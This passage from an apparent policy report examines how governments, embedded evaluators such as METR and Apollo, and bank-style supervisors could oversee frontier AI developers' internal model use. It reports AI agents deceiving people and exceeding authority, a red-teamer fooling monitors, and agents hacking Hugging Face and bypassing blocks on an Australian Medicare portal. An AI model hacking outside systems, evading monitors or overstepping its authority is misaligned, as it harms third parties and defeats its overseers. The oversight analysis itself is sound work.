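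The US government caused some of that delay. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it had no other easy way to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile".

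Britain lost some access on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, although comparable US bodies had received it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

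Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a US official saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy had exceptions or US officials finished their tests early enough for UK AISI to run its own.

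De Zoete defended the voluntary system even then, writing that "trusted relationships" still let the institute test models that represent major jumps in capability. By mid-October there was some evidence for this. The Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its request (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*), and UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

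A British law giving UK AISI a right of access might not have helped much in September, because a US company would probably obey its own government first. CAISI's position is safer because it is part of the US government, which made the request, but it still relies on each developer to tell it that a model exists.

Governments could keep negotiating with developers but make the resulting agreements binding. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, negotiates terms with each company, but by law the agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A former CFIUS staff member applies that test to the White House accord of September 2026 in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, and concludes that nothing in the accord legally compels the companies to change their behaviour. CFIUS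 can insist on such terms because it has legal authority over the transactions it reviews. The AI institutes would need comparable authority before developers had much reason to sign binding agreements with them.

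## Outside evaluators and auditors who read internal documents

A private expert can read a company's papers and report on what they contain, so officials don't always have to read them themselves. British financial regulators have used this arrangement for years.

### The British skilled person review

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, a British regulator can order a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover, and either appoints the expert itself or approves the firm's choice. In both cases, the firm pays and must give the expert whatever help they reasonably need. The report goes to the regulator, which doesn't normally publish it.

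If a regulator doubts that a bank's checks on money laundering work, a skilled person (an outside expert) might spend months reading customer files and interviewing compliance staff. The regulator then reads one report instead of thousands of files, and can still demand the files if something in the report looks odd. The expert has some reason to please the bank, which pays the bill, but a stronger reason to satisfy the regulator, which can refuse to approve the expert next time.

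In AI, the developer has usually invited the expert and negotiated the terms. The public then reads the expert's report, often with passages removed, and no official has a right to the full version.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out its case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, and its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, is the most detailed public account of how such a review works. Anthropic argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that actions the model took on its own, such as planting flaws in safety research or poisoning the training data of future models, would contribute to a later catastrophe.

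Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also answered more than two dozen questions, mostly through a shared Slack channel and comments on the document. The review took about a month.

Some of the answers exposed weaknesses that METR could hardly have found from outside. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic check of the tasks the scan missed. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks. The flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

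METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but had two main objections. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, in which case its good behaviour would prove less. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, up from about 10%.

METR also reviewed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It considered whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether each removal balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found all five removals broadly reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could safely publish part of one passage. Readers can't check METR's judgment, but having it is better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

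Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review, but METR only had to make one minor point less specific. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. As long as companies can veto reviews, a published review is weak evidence of how critical evaluators can be, since the public wouldn't see one that a company had blocked.

### A miscounted survey answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of the company's researchers. Most of the company's tests had become too easy to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

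The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Employees also learned from the survey that Anthropic would use the results to help rule out a higher level of risk, and METR thought this might have encouraged reassuring answers.

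Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more sceptical on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

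This error is small, but a California official reading an internal-use summary would almost certainly miss errors like it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error. Bank examiners similarly tell banks to revise their accounts, but banks have to comply.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) states that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A reviewer of a model used only inside the company would have no such public record.

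The review took nine weeks, and METR published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section of the risk report nor the review covered.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried to avoid this problem in its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026 by assessing companies at a point in time instead of waiting for each new model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how staff used those models. Each company also received a private report, according to METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026).

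The assessment asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes three parts to the work:

- **Ability.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
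- **Motive.** METR collected incidents from public documents, its own tests and private reports from the companies. Agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no serious attempt to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** METR studied how well each company could catch an agent that misbehaved. Monitoring systems had caught many real cases, but their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool some of them.

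METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

David Rein's three weeks inside Anthropic, mentioned earlier, provided some of the evidence on monitoring. He played a misbehaving model and defeated monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to his notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks that with access they would have caught him almost immediately. A current model has to do most of its hard thinking in writing, which a monitor can read.

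METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, but it still depended partly on what the companies chose to say. For example, its confidence in monitoring relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. An examiner with a bank supervisor's powers could ask for the training records behind such a statement.

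### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit only two days on site to investigate. It later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More access might not have helped without more time or more people.

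### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. *Apollo Research's Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing (2026)*, from a group that tests models for deception, gives the main argument for such access. Evaluators have often tested a model only just before its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

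In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture details. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

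These terms are much better than those of the spring reviews. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

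Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work permanently at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The arrangement is close to the sixth level of the access scale, continuing presence. But the reported terms don't mention board papers or meetings with directors, and Anthropic's own risk assessment teams may not see those papers either.

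The team also has only six people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. In 2014 the New York Fed assigned more than three times as many people to each of its largest banks, and those people didn't also have to design new ways to test for danger, as this team does.

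### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task and different terms.

**Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

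**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second test of its monitoring systems.

**Transluce**, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar problems, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

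Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Critics say the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen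 the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her manager cut a test short. If no document shows this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what she said.

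Staff may also be nervous about talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which could make even generous access to staff less useful.

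### Audits in state law and the White House accord

AI developers host embedded evaluators voluntarily, but Illinois' SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. The state's requirement for developers to have a safety framework begins at the same time, so auditors will have something definite to check the company against.

How much officials learn will depend on the auditors' access. An auditor who read only the framework and the company's public reports would add little, but one who could read test logs and question the safety team might catch errors like the miscounted survey answer. Officials would also need the auditor's full report, because a developer could write a reassuring summary of a critical audit, just as it could of its own assessment.

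California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. The policy writer Leicht mentions that in 2026 California joined a few other states in adopting independent verification organisations, a form of private oversight similar to SB 813's. If developers can choose among competing certifiers, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one, so the state would need to check the certifiers' work.

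The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also relies on private reviewers. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It also covers a board committee, which could let an auditor report to someone other than the managers under review. According to the CNBC report, the September pledges left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and whom they would report to. OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

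### How outside evaluators compare with a public supervisor

| | UK skilled person | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | US bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Regulator, or firm with its approval | Anthropic | OpenAI | Regulator |
| Access to staff | Firm must help | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | Mainly staff OpenAI has approved | Directors, managers and risk staff |
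| Who receives the findings | Regulator | Public, after redactions | Public, after redactions | Bank and the examiner's agency |
| Must the company act on them | If the regulator requires it | No | No | Yes, for formal findings |

An evaluator's independence depends partly on its financial ties to the developer. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues against this kind of commercial tie.

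An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer to invite it back. Leicht accepts that evaluators who know a company well may be reluctant to confront it, but expects this to improve if governments require the reviews, because evaluators could then risk annoying the company. The British arrangement supports him to some extent. The firm pays the skilled person but can't cancel the review, so the skilled person can still criticize the firm.

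Evaluators may be better than officials at comparing companies. METR studied four leading developers at once, while the Federal Reserve now restricts its examiners' reviews of several banks together. Evaluators also have expertise that governments struggle to hire, and Leicht thinks developers' staff would talk more freely to them than to the NSA. But a developer can decline to take part, and the one that declines may have the weakest controls.

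Outside evaluators differ most from bank supervisors in what they can do after a review. METR could only recommend that Anthropic monitor more of its staff's use of Claude Code, whereas a bank supervisor could have set a deadline and followed up. Public findings may persuade a company to act, and they can help officials decide where to look. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

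Leicht wants the US government to give evaluators a mandate and a direct line to officials. The evaluators would investigate incidents and monitor AI companies continuously, and the government would decide what to do about their findings. He admits that officials would need some of the expertise they were trying to borrow in order to oversee the evaluators.

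## What outsiders would see of internal deployment

The METR team now working at Anthropic can watch the company's staff use an unreleased model, which almost nobody else outside a developer can do. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the law: its scope is unclear, checks happen only at fixed moments, and officials depend on the developer's own account.

### The three gaps since January 2026

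The scope of the rules has become only a little clearer. California and New York expressly cover internal use. They require developers' frameworks to describe how the developer reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". It could depend on how many people use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its work. Illinois borrowed much of California's wording in July, so it probably has the same problem. Kwon and Casper expect the EU's AI Act to cover most working internal models, but others dispute this, as described earlier.

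The timing gap also remains. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company treats each change as minor, it doesn't have to tell a state agency anything until the next quarterly summary. One assessed model can also become several, each adapted to a different job. The EU Code of Practice does better because new tools or extra computing power can require a signatory to update its Model Report, but the company judges whether the change is big enough.

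Officials' dependence on the company has changed the most. Kwon and Casper wrote that powers to demand documents would go unused until something outside the company alerted officials. As they would have predicted, the European Commission has had such powers since August but asked its first safety questions after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins became public. New York officials will soon know which developers they oversee, because developers have to register, but not which models those developers run in-house.

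People still disagree about how much California can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as part of an approach that trusts companies to manage risks and empowers government to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism for independent verification in the law. They seem to be right about the internal-use summaries, since SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand the assessment behind one. The Carnegie report also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

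Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing one. Lawmakers could base developers' duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well, but officials would struggle to check it. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Lawmakers could also require companies to log every change to a system, which would help most with the timing gap and give a supervisor something to inspect.

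### What developers could disclose

The state laws require a summary but do not specify its contents. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of content. They choose one question from each category that developers should answer first, because the answer would be useful and carry little cost or risk for the company.

| Category | Examples | Priority question |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; share of computing power spent running internal models | How do internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? |
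| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how? |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it | What safeguards are in place? |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access | Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them? |

Developers would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular standalone report to a chapter in the documents that accompany a new model, because a lot of internal work isn't tied to a release. They mention a suggestion that each report's length should depend on how much the risk has changed. After a quarter with little change, the company could mostly confirm its previous report.

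The public would get an outline, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details in confidence. This protects trade secrets, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company might examine its own practices less closely if it had to publish what it found, and might rush if it had to report often.

Charnock and colleagues give lower priority to the number of internal deployments and how long each has been running. This seems a mistake if the reader is a government official, who needs a list of the models in use to tell whether a report covers everything. They expect companies to compile such a list anyway when they start reporting, so sharing it with officials would take little extra work.

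Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but some answers would be easier to check than others. Someone with access to the company's code records could recalculate the share of training changes that a human reviewed. A description of the safeguards, however, could be accurate and still omit how often they fail.

### One model from January to July

In the earlier invented example, a company's new model can start training runs without a person's approval. The company gives the model to its engineers and researchers on 11 January 2027, after New York's and Illinois' laws have taken effect. The model writes code that the company uses to train its next model. On 8 March, while doing this work, it breaks into a supplier's server and copies some data, but nobody is hurt. The company discovers the break-in on 22 March and releases the model on 12 July.

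The table below depends on these assumptions:

- The company is a "large" developer with staff in New York. It has signed the EU Code and plans to sell the model in the EU, but its EU staff don't use the model before July.
- It completes a risk assessment of internal use in January and sends summaries to the states on the last day of each quarter.
- It decides that the break-in is not serious enough to report to the states. It does tell the AI Office within five days of discovering it, as the Code requires for serious cybersecurity breaches.
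- A government institute receives the model 30 days before release.
- An outside evaluator works inside the company on terms like METR's at Anthropic.
- A bank-style supervisor receives risk and incident reports every week, and can read the papers of whichever body approved the model's internal use.

| Who | Days from 11 January until it knows of the internal use | Days from 8 March until it knows of the break-in | Level of access by July |
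|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 0 | 14 | |
| Cal OES | 79, if the summary identifies the model | Perhaps never | Filed summary |
| New York's DIGIT | 79, if the summary identifies the model | Perhaps never | Filed summary |
| AI Office | 75, from the incident report | 19 | Full assessment; underlying records on request |
| Government institute | 152, if the company mentions it when sharing the model | When the company chooses | The model itself, with few papers |
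| Embedded evaluator | About 0 | About 14 | Continuing presence, without board papers |
| Public | 182, if the company mentions it at release | When the company or supplier chooses | Published document |
| Bank-style supervisor | 7 at most | 14 to 21 | Continuing presence, with board papers |

The figures depend on the assumptions. If the company did treat the break-in as a critical safety incident, New York would hear about it within 17 days and California within 29. If the company had no embedded evaluator, outside testers might first see the model just before its release. The AI Office might know before January that the model existed, because the company has to notify it during development, but the notification might not reveal that staff had started using the model. Without the break-in, the AI Office might learn of the internal use only from the Model Report in July.

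The public would learn little about the first six months even in July. California's required release report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, but the law doesn't expressly require the company to describe what the model did before release. By then the model would have been writing training code for half a year, and any hidden flaws might already have affected its successor.

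The supervisor learns about internal use within a week, while the state agencies wait 11 weeks for a summary that might not name the model. Its advantage is much smaller for the break-in, because neither the supervisor nor the embedded evaluator is likely to know about it until the company does.

### The Hugging Face attack

The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face much faster than the table suggests, because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face's reconstruction, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, dates the attack to between 9 and 13 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were behind the attack, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Some of the agents used a model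 that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI established only on 20 July that the AI agents behind the attack on Hugging Face were its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. By then, it had been public for four days that an AI agent had carried out the attack.

OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. California's reporting law did not apply because the state said the attack fell below the threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), whereas a bank supervisor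 would already have had the right to read such records at a bank.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, so the state is relying on general law. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

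If the figures are right, OpenAI knew of more than 50 incidents that it had not made public. The total came out only through an investigation, and Bonta says OpenAI has not given him detailed information about dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (NPR, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

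### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent bypassed blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI was testing an internal model and had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

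- **19 June (18 June in the United States):** The agent enters the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past tests and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms the security flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline.
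- **17 September:** The responsible minister's advisers hear about it.
- **19 September:** The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **Late September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the Medicare incident and another four to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). On 16 September it published a framework for reporting such incidents, along with six examples. The Medicare incident wasn't among them, apparently because OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

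The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it might still find older incidents.

The Australian government also added delays. Its AI Safety Institute, perhaps the body best able to interpret the incident, heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the incident before the government was ready, and the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Telling officials about an incident therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will hear about it promptly.

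The Medicare case suggests that the table's timings are optimistic. The invented company discovered its break-in after 14 days, while OpenAI took up to 55. If the invented company had also taken 55 days, the AI Office would have heard after about 60 days and the bank-style supervisor after as many as 62, while the state agencies might still have heard nothing.

### When the company itself does not know

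An examiner who read OpenAI's board papers, risk assessments and audit reports in July would almost certainly not have learned of the Medicare incident, because the company had not yet found it. The evidence was in the records of what OpenAI's agents had done, but the company found it only through a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A team of 20 examiners could not read that many records, so they would need their own software to search them and a rough idea of what to look for.

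Papers about monitoring might have been more useful. NPR reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If those researchers had put their concerns in writing before June, a supervisor could have read them and asked why managers had not acted. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that agents were escaping from their test environments. Any records of those escapes would have been an even clearer warning.

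Safety researchers at every AI developer probably ask for more monitoring than they get. It is easier to see in hindsight which request mattered, and a supervisor reading dozens of them might not have pressed the right one. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of access and still misjudged how vulnerable the bank was.

The case for access is much stronger once a company knows about an incident. A supervisor that received weekly incident reports could have learned of the Medicare access by about 19 August, three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, and pressed OpenAI to contact the agency directly. It could also have read about the other incidents as OpenAI recorded them, whereas California had to open an investigation to learn about them.

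On 20 September, an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run. According to California's complaint, as summarised by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. A supervisor probably couldn't have reacted faster, but afterwards it could have required OpenAI to make such runs stop automatically and tested whether they did.

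A rule requiring companies to monitor their models would deal more directly with incidents that nobody has noticed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to add such a rule to SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. A supervisor could check whether the monitoring worked by staging a harmless break-in and timing how long the company took to notice.

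## Confidentiality, legal privilege and limits on compelled access

A supervisor that received a developer's incident reports every week would soon hold information that rivals, hackers and people suing the company would want. Banks have given supervisors this kind of information for decades under rules that limit who else can see it, but AI developers would have much less protection.

### A bank memo in an examiner's hands

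If a bank's lawyers write a memo warning of a serious gap in its money-laundering checks and an examiner takes a copy, that copy becomes confidential supervisory information, the US legal term for material that supervisors produce or obtain in their work. Nobody may disclose it without the regulator's consent. The bank can't publish an examiner's letter or its own supervisory rating either.

The regulator can share the copy within limits. An older version of the Federal Reserve's rules, Chan Robles' *Confidential Information Made Available to Supervised Institutions*, covers sharing with other supervisors and, in some circumstances, law enforcement agencies. An examiner who reveals a borrower's name or collateral to an unauthorized person commits a federal crime under 18 USC 1906 (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1906*). A journalist's request under the federal Freedom of Information Act would also fail,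 because the Act exempts bank examination papers.

The original memo stays in the bank's files as an ordinary business document, and someone suing the bank can still request it from the bank. The secrecy rules prevent people from getting documents through the supervisor instead, but they don't protect anything a court would have made the bank produce.

A litigant might instead subpoena the regulator, which can then claim the bank examination privilege. This privilege belongs to the agency and covers its opinions and recommendations, but not plain facts. A court can override it for a good enough reason. In 1992, a federal appeals court explained that the privilege exists because supervision is informal and more or less continuous, so bankers have to be open with examiners and examiners have to be frank in return. Delaware law is stricter and keeps supervisory information out of civil cases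 altogether, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*.

### Showing a supervisor legal advice

The memo in this example is also legal advice, which a client can normally keep from its opponents in court. A client usually loses ("waives") this privilege by showing the advice to an outsider. Some companies have argued for selective waiver, which would let them show advice to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. Most courts have rejected this argument, according to the law firm K&L Gates. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California held that giving privileged papers to the government waives the privilege "as to the world at large".

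Congress made an exception for banks in 12 USC 1828(x), which lets a bank give a privileged document to a banking agency during supervision without losing its privilege against anyone else. Bank regulators can also interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, while Justice Department investigators usually have to avoid privileged matters, according to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*.

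Lawyers disagree about whether supervisors can force a bank to hand over legal advice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau claimed this power in *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012) and cited similar claims by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell argues the opposite in *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*. The dispute is less important than it sounds, because 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x) removes a bank's main reason for refusing, which is the risk that giving advice to a supervisor would waive privilege against third parties.

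A new AI supervisor would start with the same gap in privilege protection that the CFPB had. When Congress created the CFPB, it didn't add it to the list in 1828(x) of agencies that can receive privileged documents without the company waiving privilege. Some companies feared they would lose their privilege by complying with the CFPB's requests. In January 2012 the agency told them that handing over a document under compulsion was not a voluntary disclosure and so would not waive privilege. It then wrote this position into a rule. Most of the 26 comment letters supported the rule, though several asked the agency to wait for Congress, which added the CFPB to the list that December.

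Developers that share privileged papers voluntarily have a weaker claim to keep the privilege. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology once gave privileged papers to Defense Department auditors and argued that its contract had obliged it to. A federal appeals court still called the disclosure voluntary, because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor (Mondaq, *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*). A developer that showed its lawyers' advice to CAISI or METR would find it even harder to argue that it had been obliged to. Anthropic withholds privileged material from the METR team embedded in the company, perhaps for this reason.

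The danger is real because many parties are now suing developers. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that, days before California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development. A legal duty to show papers to a supervisor, combined with a rule like 1828(x), would protect developers better in such cases than today's voluntary agreements.

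### Secrecy rules for AI filings

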